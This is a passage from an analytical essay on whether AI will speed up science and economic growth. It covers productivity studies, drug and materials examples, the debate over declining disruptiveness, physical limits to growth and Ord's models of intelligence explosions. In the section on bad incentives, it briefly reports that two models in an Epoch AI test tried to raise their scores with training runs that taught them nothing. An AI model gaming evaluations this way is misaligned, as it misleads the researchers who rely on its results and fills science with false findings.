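Companies' own accounts of AI research are much more positive than these tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies "now code entirely through AI systems". OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues note that the smaller model's 81-page technical report doesn't mention this. In the survey that Cunningham and colleagues used, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive.

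Controlled measurements are rarer and have been less favourable. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

That trial used models that are now far out of date, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is today. It is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because the programmers were wrong even about whether AI had helped or hindered them. The surveys and the trial measure different things. A researcher who uses AI to run ten extra experiments may feel several times as productive, but if nine of them were hardly worth running, the company learns little more than before. A company could test how much AI helps by giving some research teams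 less access to it and comparing what they discover, but it would have a strong reason not to limit access while competing with rivals to release the best model.

### Seven hours a week

Outside AI companies, the largest source of data is a study in *AI in Science* by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google. Imas, one of the study's leaders, has bet with Moll against very rapid economic growth. The study combines 15 million anonymous interactions with Google's AI model Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists.

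Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day. They use general models such as Gemini mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for tasks such as predicting protein shapes. They said AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and they put most of that time back into research.

A scientist who saves seven hours in a 45-hour week can do the same work in 38 hours, and so can do about 18% more in the full week. If every researcher in the world gained that much, then with Jones's returns to research of one-third, technology would eventually be about 6% more advanced than otherwise, which is nearly three years of progress at 2% a year. This gain is useful but small compared with the forecasts of a century of progress in a decade, and it would happen only once unless the time saved kept growing.

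Measuring the gain in hours might also overstate it. The scientists reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spending substantial time checking AI output. AI had sped up having ideas and analysing data, but not physical experiments, so work piled up waiting for experiments, as the theory of weak links predicts. All these figures are the scientists' own estimates, and Google has a commercial interest in the answer.

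### Laboratories and patients

Machines have also begun to analyse experimental data largely by themselves. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay on AI and scientific institutions, gives the example of Kosmos, a system that the research organisations FutureHouse and Edison Scientific released in late 2025. Given a dataset and a goal, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours reading papers, writing code and proposing explanations. Its developers said that independent scientists judged 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate, and that early users thought one run matched about six months of their own work. That comparison leaves out the time needed to collect the data and to find the roughly one in five statements that were wrong.

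The company Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to choose the protein it targets. The company had a candidate ready in early 2021, after about 18 months. The results of a trial in 71 patients appeared in 2025, by which time testing had already taken more than twice as long as design. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those who took a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, so doctors still need larger and longer ones.

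Laboratory research without patients can be slow too. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, an essay on the obstacles scientists face, lists failed experiments, waiting lists for shared instruments, and approvals and legal agreements that take many months. Some of these delays are institutional, so universities and regulators could shorten them, but an AI system that analyses data faster does not shorten them on its own.

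### More papers, narrower science?

AI can help each scientist produce more without science as a whole discovering more. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* cites two large studies on this. In one, Kusumegi and colleagues examined papers posted online before formal publication. Scientists who appeared to have started writing with language models then posted about a third more papers in physics and mathematics, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences.

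Hao and colleagues studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI-assisted papers covered a range of topics almost 5% narrower. One likely reason is that AI works best where data are already plentiful, which draws researchers towards established questions. Scientists in Google's survey also reported a tilt towards safer questions.

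These comparisons are observational. Ambitious scientists with large budgets may be more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot, so AI probably accounts for only part of the threefold difference. The 5% narrowing is also small, and could be worthwhile if work on the remaining topics went much faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Could AI slow science?* (2025) argues more broadly that AI might do harm. It starts from what they call the production–progress paradox: scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but progress has not kept pace. They blame this partly on a system that rewards scientists for publishing. If they are right, AI that makes papers easier to write will increase the number of papers without removing this cause of the slowdown. Aiken (2026) likewise warns that AI could entrench science's existing faults by rewarding the number of publications.

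Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI makes mistakes easier, because scientists can now use methods they don't fully understand. In a review, they found errors in more than 600 papers that had used machine learning. AI might also delay better theories. Astronomers once put the Earth at the centre of their model and still predicted the planets' movements fairly well, by adding more and more circles. A machine that improved such predictions could have made the search for the right explanation seem less urgent.

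The essay opens with AI leaders' predictions of curing cancer and making a century of progress in a decade. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay, titled *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a reader objected that it then turns to a completely different topic, because it doesn't address whether future AI could do what those leaders describe.

The objection is fair about full automation, because evidence about scientists who use AI to publish more can't show what would happen if machines did the science. But bad incentives could remain after machines replaced human scientists. Companies train AI systems to achieve high scores, and in Epoch AI's test two models tried to improve their scores with training runs that taught them nothing. A million automated researchers that behaved like that would produce an enormous number of false discoveries for somebody to sort through.

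### A speed-up or an acceleration?

Only a large change would show up in national productivity statistics. If every researcher did 18% more work, progress would at first rise from 2% to about 2.4% a year, and the boost would then fade. If recessions and other disturbances typically move productivity growth 1.5 percentage points away from its average in any one year, economists would need more than 50 years of data to be reasonably confident that the average had risen by 0.4 points. If progress doubled to 4%, they would need two or three years.

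By 2025, the tests that Trammell and Korinek describe had found little evidence that explosive growth was approaching. The proofs of autumn 2026 are too recent to have affected any statistics. Firms also need time to turn a discovery into a product and then to buy the equipment that uses it, so flat productivity is weak evidence of what is happening in laboratories now.

The sudden run of mathematical results is also compatible with either continued acceleration or a slowdown. Once machines can solve a certain kind of problem, they can work through a backlog built up over centuries. Solutions then arrive very quickly for a while, but slow down when only harder problems remain. For mathematics to keep accelerating, each set of results would have to make the next set come faster. There is a hint of this in Alpöge's timeline, which begins with another company's result from a few weeks earlier,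 but mathematicians have always built on one another's work.

Better scores on research tests don't settle the matter either. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier, but AI companies also hired more staff and bought more computers over that year, so models would have improved even without a feedback loop. To separate the loop's effect from that of extra staff and computers, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, what they spend on each part of research, and what share of their technical advances AI produced. If that share rose from one model to the next, and algorithms improved faster even though staff and computing power grew no faster than before, that would be direct evidence that the loop was driving an acceleration.

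## Are science and technology running out of easy gains?

Science and technology as a whole may have a backlog like the one machines have begun to clear in mathematics. If the number of important discoveries is limited, and people have already made many of them, automated research would soon make the rest.

The maturity objection is that the stock of discoveries is finite, so extra effort can only bring forward the date when it runs out. This is stronger than the claim that ideas get harder to find. If ideas only got harder to find, each improvement would take more effort than the last, but there would always be another, and enough effort could raise technology to any level.

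Suppose a field has 1,000 important discoveries left, and its researchers find 2% of those remaining each year. Machines then increase the research effort tenfold, raising the rate to 20%.

| Years from now | Discoveries a year, present effort | Total found | Discoveries a year, ten times the effort | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 5 | 18 | 95 | 74 | 632 |
| 10 | 16 | 181 | 27 | 865 |
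| 20 | 13 | 330 | 4 | 982 |
| 50 | 7 | 632 | 0 | 1,000 |

After about 13 years, the automated field makes fewer discoveries a year than it would have made without machines. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, having ten times the researchers left technology permanently 2.1 times as advanced, but here the extra researchers don't change where the field ends up. A feedback loop that kept adding researchers would only use up the stock of discoveries sooner.

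### The end of fundamental science

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress was close to its end. According to reviews of the book by the Caltech professors Dickerson and Delbrück, Stent held that progress had been speeding up for millennia, but that people noticed only about 200 years ago, when it became fast enough to see within a lifetime. He expected it to level off soon. He thought chemistry and biology were finite subjects that would soon run out of deep problems. Physics was not finite in this way, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its aims less clear. Mathematics was also endless, but he doubted that evolution had equipped human brains for its future problems. He also thought that prosperity would weaken people's will to pursue further progress.

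Only Stent's point about chemistry and biology concerns a finite stock of discoveries. It had some support at the time. Time magazine reported that the geneticist Bentley Glass, outgoing president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, had said that the laws of life were "finite in number" and that people now understood most of them. Stent's doubts about brains and willpower concern human researchers, and machines might not share those weaknesses.

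Dickerson complained that Stent was inconsistent in arguing that chemistry was finished because its subject was finite and physics because its subject was infinite. His better objection was an analogy with early farming, when people domesticated many plants and animals and then added relatively few for thousands of years. A Stone Age observer who measured progress by the number of domesticated species would have concluded that it was over, even though writing, metalworking and cities were still to come. People who estimate how many discoveries remain may likewise be counting only the kinds they already know.

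The science journalist John Horgan took up the question after reading Stent, according to a review in Salon (1996). He wrote *The End of Science* (1996) and summarised his argument in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997). He thinks the scientific picture of the world, from quarks to galaxies and from the big bang to human beings, is essentially true and will still be true in 1,000 years. Later discoveries can therefore fill in details but probably can't match quantum mechanics or evolution by natural selection. Many of the remaining deep questions are, in his view, beyond any feasible experiment. Testing superstring theory directly, for example, would require a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around.

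The usual reply is that people also thought science was finished a century ago. Horgan answers that nineteenth-century physicists did not think this, and that a few centuries of rapid discovery do not guarantee more. That is a fair point, and it applies equally to anyone who extrapolates technological progress.

Horgan's thesis has less bearing on technology than its title suggests. He considers a theory more fundamental the more widely it applies in space and time, and only a few theories can apply everywhere. By this standard, Watson and Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA was a detail, although he accepts that its practical consequences were enormous. He could be right about physics even if medicine and manufacturing keep improving for centuries.

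### Price's S-curve

Price, the historian who noted that most scientists who had ever lived were still alive, reached a similar conclusion in 1963 by counting people. If science kept doubling every 15 years or so, it would eventually need more scientists than there were human beings. He therefore expected its growth to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. In the simplest version, the amount added each year depends on the level already reached and the room left above it. This amount grows until the halfway point and then shrinks, so it can be setting records shortly before the slowdown starts.

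Price thought that the growth of science was already close to slowing. Sixty years later, UNESCO's count of researchers was still growing by 4.4% a year. At that rate, there would be as many researchers in about 150 years as there are people alive today. The number of scientists therefore certainly has a ceiling, but this doesn't limit the number of discoveries. Machine researchers would raise the ceiling, so Price's argument is a reason to automate research as well as to expect human science to slow down.

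### Inventions that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that technology is running out of easy gains. Between 1870 and 1970, most American homes acquired running water, indoor toilets, electric light and central heating. Cars replaced horses, and jets replaced trains for long journeys. Each of these changes could happen only once. When every home has a tap, no later invention can save anyone the work of carrying water. Airliners fly no faster now than around 1960. Gordon thought more recent inventions had changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and computing.

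His history helps explain why growth was unusually fast in the middle of the twentieth century, but we can't infer from a list of past inventions how many more are possible. For some technologies, we can use physics to calculate how much improvement remains. Vinding points out in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that many machines already achieve a large fraction of the maximum possible efficiency. The table compares two of his examples with computing, for which he cites a limit that the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated.

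| Technology | Level reached | Physical ceiling | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | about 90% efficient | 100% | 0.15 |
| Best solar panels | just over 40% efficient | below 100% | at most 1.3 |
| Computing in a one-kilogram machine | 10^10 operations a second (around 2000) | 10^51 operations a second | 136 |

A motor that is already 90% efficient can never deliver more than about 11% extra work from the same electricity, however much research goes into it. Computing still has vastly more room for improvement, even after 25 years of faster chips, though nobody knows how to build anything close to Lloyd's machine.

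Technologies can also improve in ways other than efficiency. Manufacturers learned to make solar panels with less material and labour, so the panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s even though their efficiency rose only modestly. A field can therefore be mature on one measure while still improving fast on the one that matters most to its users.

### Is research becoming less disruptive?

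If important discoveries were running out, researchers would probably spend more time refining old ideas and less time replacing them. *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2023) reported such a trend across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Its measure, the CD index, relies on the assumption that people stop citing older work once a discovery makes it obsolete.

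A paper's score is based on all the papers from the next five years that cite it, its references, or both. The score is the number that cite only the paper, minus the number that cite both, divided by the total. If six later papers cite only the new paper, one cites both and three cite only the references, the score is (6 − 1) ÷ 10, or 0.5. Scores range from −1 to 1. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62. Another Nobel-winning paper, in which Kohn and Sham used existing theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22.

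Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score fell from 0.36 to about zero in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, but their share fell because the total number of papers grew so much. Park and colleagues argued that the similar decline in every field is evidence against the idea that easy discoveries are running out, because fields of different ages would be unlikely to use them up at the same pace.

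A similar decline everywhere could also come from a fault in the measure. A paper without references scores exactly 1 as soon as anybody cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in the plotting software had left about 970,000 papers with this score out of a chart of the original data. They also looked up 100 papers that an open database listed as having no references, and 93 did have some. Such errors were more common in older records, which made early science look more disruptive than it was. Without the papers that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

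Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. It included editorials, obituaries and 26 Dr. Seuss books, which cite nothing. They applied the critics' statistical model to their original data and still found that the average score for papers fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which is close to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

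The two results could be reconciled if most of the original decline was an error and the rest was real. A fall of 0.082 is between a sixth and a quarter of the fall in the original averages, though this comparison is rough because the model also adjusts for other changes in how scientists publish. The two groups continued the argument in *Nature* in August 2026, and Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, judged that the exchange had not settled the dispute. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics, said in a statement from his university, VUB, that their correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking either.

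Other critics doubt that the index measures breakthroughs at all. Reference lists have become much longer, so a later paper is more likely to cite at least one of the works on any given list. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, showed that this pushes scores towards zero even if the science is just as original. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes work by Newig and colleagues in which high scores in the social sciences more often reflected relabelled ideas or missing citations than breakthroughs.

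On the other side, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its co-authors, and many of the studies apply versions of the same index to the same few databases, so their findings are far from independent. But some don't use citations and instead compare car models, the wording of patents or how often new firms displace old ones. The exceptions to the decline are mostly young or fast-changing fields. For example, papers on AI became more disruptive after 2014, as did papers on fetal surgery over the period studied.

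Some decline since 1945 therefore seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. Even a large decline would not show that science and technology are mature, because a steady number of breakthroughs from a growing number of researchers fits diminishing returns just as well. The total number of breakthroughs would have to fall despite rising effort to support the view that only a finite stock exists.

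### New curves and new combinations

Kurzweil accepts that every technology matures, but he argues that progress as a whole continues because a new technology starts its own S-curve when the old one's flattens. Computing, for example, moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

A new method can improve on the best an old one could do, but only up to the limit set by the task. Traditional light bulbs turn about 5% of their electricity into visible light, and good LEDs turn about half. No better filament could have provided that tenfold improvement, but any future technology can at most double the efficiency again. Computing could improve through five successive technologies because its limit is so far away. Kurzweil's history also doesn't guarantee that a new technology will be ready when the old one reaches its limit.

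Another reply is that inventors combine existing ideas, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A thousand ideas make 499,500 pairs, and one more idea adds a thousand pairs. Machines are well suited to searching through these combinations. Benjamin Jones gives the example of GNoME, an AI system from Google DeepMind that looks for new materials, many of which would have been hard or expensive for people to identify.

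Progress could slow even if researchers have almost endless combinations left to try, because the number of combinations matters less than how good the best ones are. Suppose the quality of new materials follows a bell curve. The best of a billion materials would then be only about 25% further above the average than the best of a million, but finding it would take a thousand times as many attempts. Somebody would also have to make and test the promising ones.

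### The burden of knowledge

Discovery may also have become harder because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new, as Benjamin Jones argued in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Researchers can respond by studying for longer, specialising more narrowly or working in larger teams, and Jones found all three trends among inventors. But longer study leaves fewer years for research, and a specialist may never come across an idea from another field that would solve their problem.

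Late starts alone explain little of the twentyfold fall in American research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. If a researcher who retires at 65 starts original work at 30 instead of 25, their career is only an eighth shorter, at 35 years instead of 40. If the burden of knowledge accounts for much of the fall, narrow expertise must matter far more. In a recent paper, Jones suggests that AI's essential advantage could be its ability to bring together knowledge from many fields.

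In *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith expects the next few decades to be an extraordinary time for science because AI is less constrained by human limits of this kind. An AI system can absorb a field's literature very quickly, change direction more easily than a person, and show human scientists where the unsolved problems are. Smith also expects machines to avoid the decline in researchers' average ability as the research workforce grows, which Ekerdt and Wu estimate at 37% to 53% for the United States.

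Halving researchers' ability would double the number needed for the same progress, which would explain only a small part of the twentyfold fall, although the two studies may not cover the same years. Smith's early evidence is modest. It includes antibodies that bind more than ten times as tightly and a possible treatment for neurodegenerative disease. He calls these efforts minor and preliminary, and most of the antibody work has not yet reached human trials.

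Smith concedes that AI might eventually run into diminishing returns too, so his forecast is compatible with the maturity objection. In the example of the field with 1,000 discoveries left, machines make more than 600 of them in the first five years, which researchers there would call a golden age.

### Finite stock or human limit?

Young fields have been easier to advance than old ones, but both explanations predict this. A young field has many discoveries left to make and little for a newcomer to learn. These two advantages were hard to separate while people did all the research. Machines that don't need long training make it possible to test each explanation separately.

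If human limits are the main problem, machines should bring the largest improvements in old fields with enormous literatures, where people have the most to learn. They should also produce many important results by connecting facts already published in different fields. If the easy discoveries are gone, old fields will be as unrewarding for machines as for people, and machines' discoveries per unit of computing will decline in a similar way.

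The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which combined two very different ideas, is some early evidence for human limits. But a mathematician chose to combine them, and mathematics has plenty of true statements left to prove. Chemistry and biology, which Stent considered finite, would be a better test.

Researchers could estimate how many discoveries remain with a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two groups of machines search separately for useful materials and each finds 100. If 50 materials are on both lists, each group has found about half of what there is, so the total is around 200. If only one is on both lists, the total is around 10,000. Groups that use similar AI systems would tend to find the same materials, which would make the total look smaller than it is. The estimate would also cover only discoveries that current methods can reach, so researchers would have to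 repeat it whenever someone invented a new instrument or search method.

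## Where must progress level off?

Even if people never ran out of things to discover, output could not keep growing at today's rate for another 10,000 years. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates that growth of 2% a year for 8,200 years would make output about 3 × 10^70 times as large as it is now. Our galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could reach another galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

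Faster growth would reach the same limit sooner. An economy that doubled every year could keep doing so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month could do so for at most about 20 years. Karnofsky concluded that the present era must end in one of three ways: growth fades, growth explodes and then hits its limits, or civilisation collapses.

### Sunlight and heat

Energy would limit growth long before the supply of atoms did. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy assumed that energy use grows by 2.3% a year, close to the historical rate, which multiplies it by ten each century. After just over 400 years, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after about 1,300, the entire output of the Sun.

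Nuclear fusion would not solve the problem, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, waste heat alone would bring the surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

Many species would die out much earlier. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) assumes that rapid warming of about 6°C would make biodiversity collapse. By its equations, that much warming would require about 500 times today's waste heat, which is roughly 270 years away at 2.3% annual growth. Cutting the waste from each unit of energy tenfold would delay the warming by only a century. Solar panels add less heat than fuel does, because they warm the planet only by absorbing light that it would otherwise reflect. Even perfect panels would delay the warming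 by only about 50 years.

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates how soon energy use would reach several such limits. The table gives the approximate number of years to each limit at three growth rates.

| Limit | 1% a year | 3% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching Earth | 910 | 300 | 61 |
| Waste heat boils water at Earth's surface | 1,000 | 330 | 67 |
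| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 200 |
| Not even travel at light speed adds new stars fast enough | 4,360 | 1,340 | 240 |

The 15% column is the least realistic. It comes from the recent growth of data centres, which used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and so can grow faster than total electricity use for a while.

Output can also grow faster than energy use. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, calculated that world energy use rose by about 2.1% a year between 1965 and 2020. Population grew by 1.5% a year, income per person by 1.7%, and output per unit of energy by 1.2%. If population stopped growing and the other two trends continued, energy use would rise by only 0.5% a year, and Earth would stay habitable for another 1,500 to 2,000 years. If income growth also slowed to 1.2%, energy use would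 stop rising. In their fuller model, heat stops growth within a few hundred years or never, depending on which plausible values they choose. They add that people could avoid the problem by moving power generation and heavy industry into space.

### Computing and distance

Automated researchers would need energy, and physics limits how much ordinary computing can be done with each joule. Landauer's limit is the least energy that ordinary computing can use to erase one bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the limit at 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, or about 10 with the intermediate steps, so a perfect chip could do about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 managed about 10^13, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement,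 though chips of the present type could improve only about 200-fold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go beyond Landauer's limit, but nobody has built a practical reversible computer.

Leaving Earth would provide more energy and matter, but the supply could not grow exponentially for ever. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) point out in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that a civilisation spreading at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time. The volume grows by 3% a year after 100 years of expansion, 0.3% after 1,000 and 0.03% after 10,000. No invention could speed this up unless physicists are wrong that nothing can travel faster than light.

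### Could value grow without more matter?

Economic output measures how much people value things, not how much material they contain. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets a basketball game on one court entertain far more people than could fit around it. Perhaps people could keep creating more value from the same matter and energy indefinitely.

Murphy doubts that the economy can keep growing once the supply of physical goods stops growing. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy at that point, and total output continues to grow tenfold per century. Physical goods would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Nobody could live without food and energy, yet they would be almost free, so one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that the physical share must stop falling at some point, and that total output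 must then stop growing too.

The second conclusion does not follow from the first. If people always spent a quarter of their income on physical goods, and the services they bought with the rest improved by 2% a year, output after inflation would still grow by 1.5% a year. Growth would fade only if better services were a poor substitute for physical goods. Physical goods would then be a weak link, and people would spend an ever larger share of their income on these goods.

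A more basic question is how good the services would have to become. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky supposes, implausibly, that the best second of somebody's life was worth as much as the world's output for a year. A "perfect year" would consist entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, their combined value would equal the world's annual output after about 9,000 years of 2% growth. (Karnofsky got 9,150 because he counted ten times too many seconds in a year, which hardly matters when growth is exponential.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be 20 billion times as valuable as a perfect year.

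He accepts that this does not prove endless growth impossible, but argues that a trend only a couple of hundred years old is a poor reason to expect anything so strange. Sandberg and Manheim reach a similar result with different assumptions. Even if people immediately turned the whole mass of the galaxy into human beings, each producing 10^100 dollars' worth of value a year, growth over the next 100,000 years would average only about 0.3% a year.

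Both arguments assume that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever makes output valuable. Statisticians might go on recording growth by comparing each year with the one before, long after comparisons with the distant past had become meaningless. Increasing value per atom could therefore postpone the levelling off by centuries or millennia, but postponing it indefinitely would require extraordinary assumptions.

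### Technological maturity

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for the point at which a civilisation's capabilities are close to the maximum attainable. A single field can mature long before that. Electric motors are already close to perfect, for example, but people cannot yet stop ageing or build a factory on Mars. At technological maturity, nearly every field would have little left to improve.

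Output could keep rising after technology had levelled off. A civilisation that knew how to build the best possible spacecraft would still need at least 60,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy. Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century* calls a civilisation "technologically mature" if it is able to begin expanding across the galaxy, and argues that there is a good chance of an explosion in productivity by 2100 that could quickly lead to such a civilisation. Someone who expects steady 2% growth can believe in the same end point but expect it many centuries later.

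### Faster than exponential, but finite

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord examines what it would take for a real feedback loop to reach infinity, as models of explosive growth do. He first shows that growth can outpace every exponential and still be finite at every date. One equation that does this is

change in A = k × A × log A

The rate of progress is k × log A, so it rises by the same amount every time technology doubles, as in the acceleration row of the opening section's table. Ord suggests that AI research might follow this equation if each machine researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. On its own this is a narrow possibility, because the result would change if discovery became even slightly harder.

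A model is much more likely to show progress levelling off if it allows for the time each cycle takes. An AI system has to design and train its successor before the successor can begin work. If every cycle has some minimum length, only a limited number fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the level of technology at that date is finite, however large the gains are. The table compares three invented cases.

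| Length of successive cycles (years) | Gain from each cycle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Squares the level of technology (2, 4, 16, 256 …) | Outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | Adds one unit | Roughly exponential growth |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 … | Adds one unit | Infinite after two years |

Small gains lead to infinity in the third case, though huge ones do not in the first, because the third case's cycles shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into two years. Solomonoff's calculation reaches infinity because it sets no minimum cycle length. Ord thinks real cycles almost certainly have one. In AI, cycles range from decades, for a new generation of chip-making machines, to seconds, for rewriting the software that surrounds a model. He expects the shortest cycles to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

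### From human speed to a plateau

Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. The last column of the table illustrates these phases with invented numbers, assuming that each cycle initially improves technology by 10%.

| Phase | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People do the research and growth is steady | Five-year cycles, 1.9% growth a year |
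| 1 | Machines take over, cycles shorten and growth accelerates | Cycles shrink from five years to three months |
| 2 | Cycles cannot get any shorter, so growth is steady but much faster | Three-month cycles, 46% growth a year |
| 3 | Technology approaches its ceiling and growth fades | The gain from each cycle falls from 10% towards zero |

All the acceleration happens in phase 1. Phase 2 requires every cycle to improve technology by the same percentage, which Ord assumes for simplicity. If ideas became harder to find and research effort did not keep up, growth would start to slow well before the ceiling.

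The last two phases together form a logistic curve, the simplest kind of S-curve. Its equation is

rate of progress = g × (1 − A/K)

where g is the growth rate far below the ceiling and K is the ceiling itself. When technology has reached 1% of the ceiling, it still grows at 99% of its full speed. At 10% of the ceiling it grows at 90%, and at half the ceiling it grows at half speed. Growth statistics would therefore give almost no warning until technology was within about a factor of ten of its limit. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling would take about 220 years if g were 2%, but less than 12 years at the speed of phase 2.

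Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop an AI system from improving:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and others are far away.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The same may be true of the best possible neural network.
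- **Training data.** Nobody has written down everything a system would need to learn.
- **The starting system.** Its own limitations might stall progress before any of the other ceilings matter.

He is modelling AI, and only some of his arguments apply to civilisation. The argument about cycles applies to any feedback loop, but civilisation's loops include mines, power stations and clinical trials, so they probably have a longer minimum length than the software loop. The limit on resources applies to everything people do. A ceiling on intelligence would not impose the same ceiling on technology, because AI systems that had stopped getting cleverer could still spend centuries making discoveries in medicine or engineering. They would be like a large, very able research workforce of fixed quality, which could speed up progress once but would not keep accelerating it by improving itself.

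### What happens before the ceiling

Progress must end, but we cannot infer from this how fast it will go beforehand. In their note on automated AI research, Davidson and colleagues treat the acceleration, the highest growth rate and the height of the plateau as separate questions. If technology can improve a millionfold, growth of 2% a year would take about 700 years to reach that limit, and growth of 20% a year would take about 76.

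The next table repeats this for other ceilings and adds a case with acceleration, in which the first doubling takes 35 years and each later one takes four-fifths as long as the one before. The table leaves out the gradual slowdown near the ceiling.

| Room for improvement | Years at 2% growth | Years at 20% growth | Years with acceleration | Length of the last doubling with acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
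| Tenfold | 116 | 13 | 91 | 18 years |
| Thousandfold | 349 | 38 | 156 | 5 years |
| Millionfold | 698 | 76 | 173 | 6 months |
| Trillionfold | 1,395 | 152 | 175 | 2 days |

A higher ceiling takes proportionally longer to reach with steady growth, but hardly affects the date with acceleration. Raising the ceiling from a millionfold to a trillionfold then adds only two years, and mainly makes the final years more extreme. If technology can improve only tenfold, growth reaches about 4% a year and then stops, which many people would not call an explosion. The two-day doubling in the bottom row is hard to believe, since no factory could respond that fast, and Ord's minimum cycle length would have stopped the acceleration long before.

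Anyone who uses saturation as an argument against acceleration therefore has to show that the ceiling is close.

### How near is the ceiling?

The most detailed estimates are for computing. Forethought estimated that AI software could still improve about a trillionfold and chip technology about a millionfold. It also estimated that AI computing could use about 100,000 times as much energy with solar power on Earth, and a further billion times as much with the Sun's whole output.

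The chip estimate is the best supported because it starts from well-established physics, though it depends on the guess of ten erasures per operation. The software estimate is much weaker. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would need about 100,000 times as much computation to train as a human brain performs during a lifetime of learning. It then guessed that an ideal learner could be between 10,000 and 10 billion times more efficient than the brain. Multiplying these figures gives a range from a billionfold to a million-billionfold, with a trillionfold in the middle. Forethought called the whole exercise a rough research note.

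A thousandfold error in these figures would change the date of the plateau very little if progress were accelerating, as the table shows. A more serious problem is that the figures describe only computing, and civilisation also needs food, buildings and transport. Suppose half of all spending goes on things that can improve a millionfold and the other half on things that cannot improve at all. If people can easily substitute one for the other, and spending stays equally split, the economy as a whole could improve a thousandfold. If people need both in fixed proportions, the half that cannot improve limits the whole economy, which could only double. At 2% growth, the economy would reach the first ceiling in nearly 350 years and the second in 35.

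Whether progress must level off also depends on how it is measured. Ord gives the example of a system whose success rate rises from 99% to 99.9%. That is an improvement of less than 1%, but the system now runs ten times as long between failures. A technology can be close to a 100% success rate and still have unlimited room to increase the time between failures.

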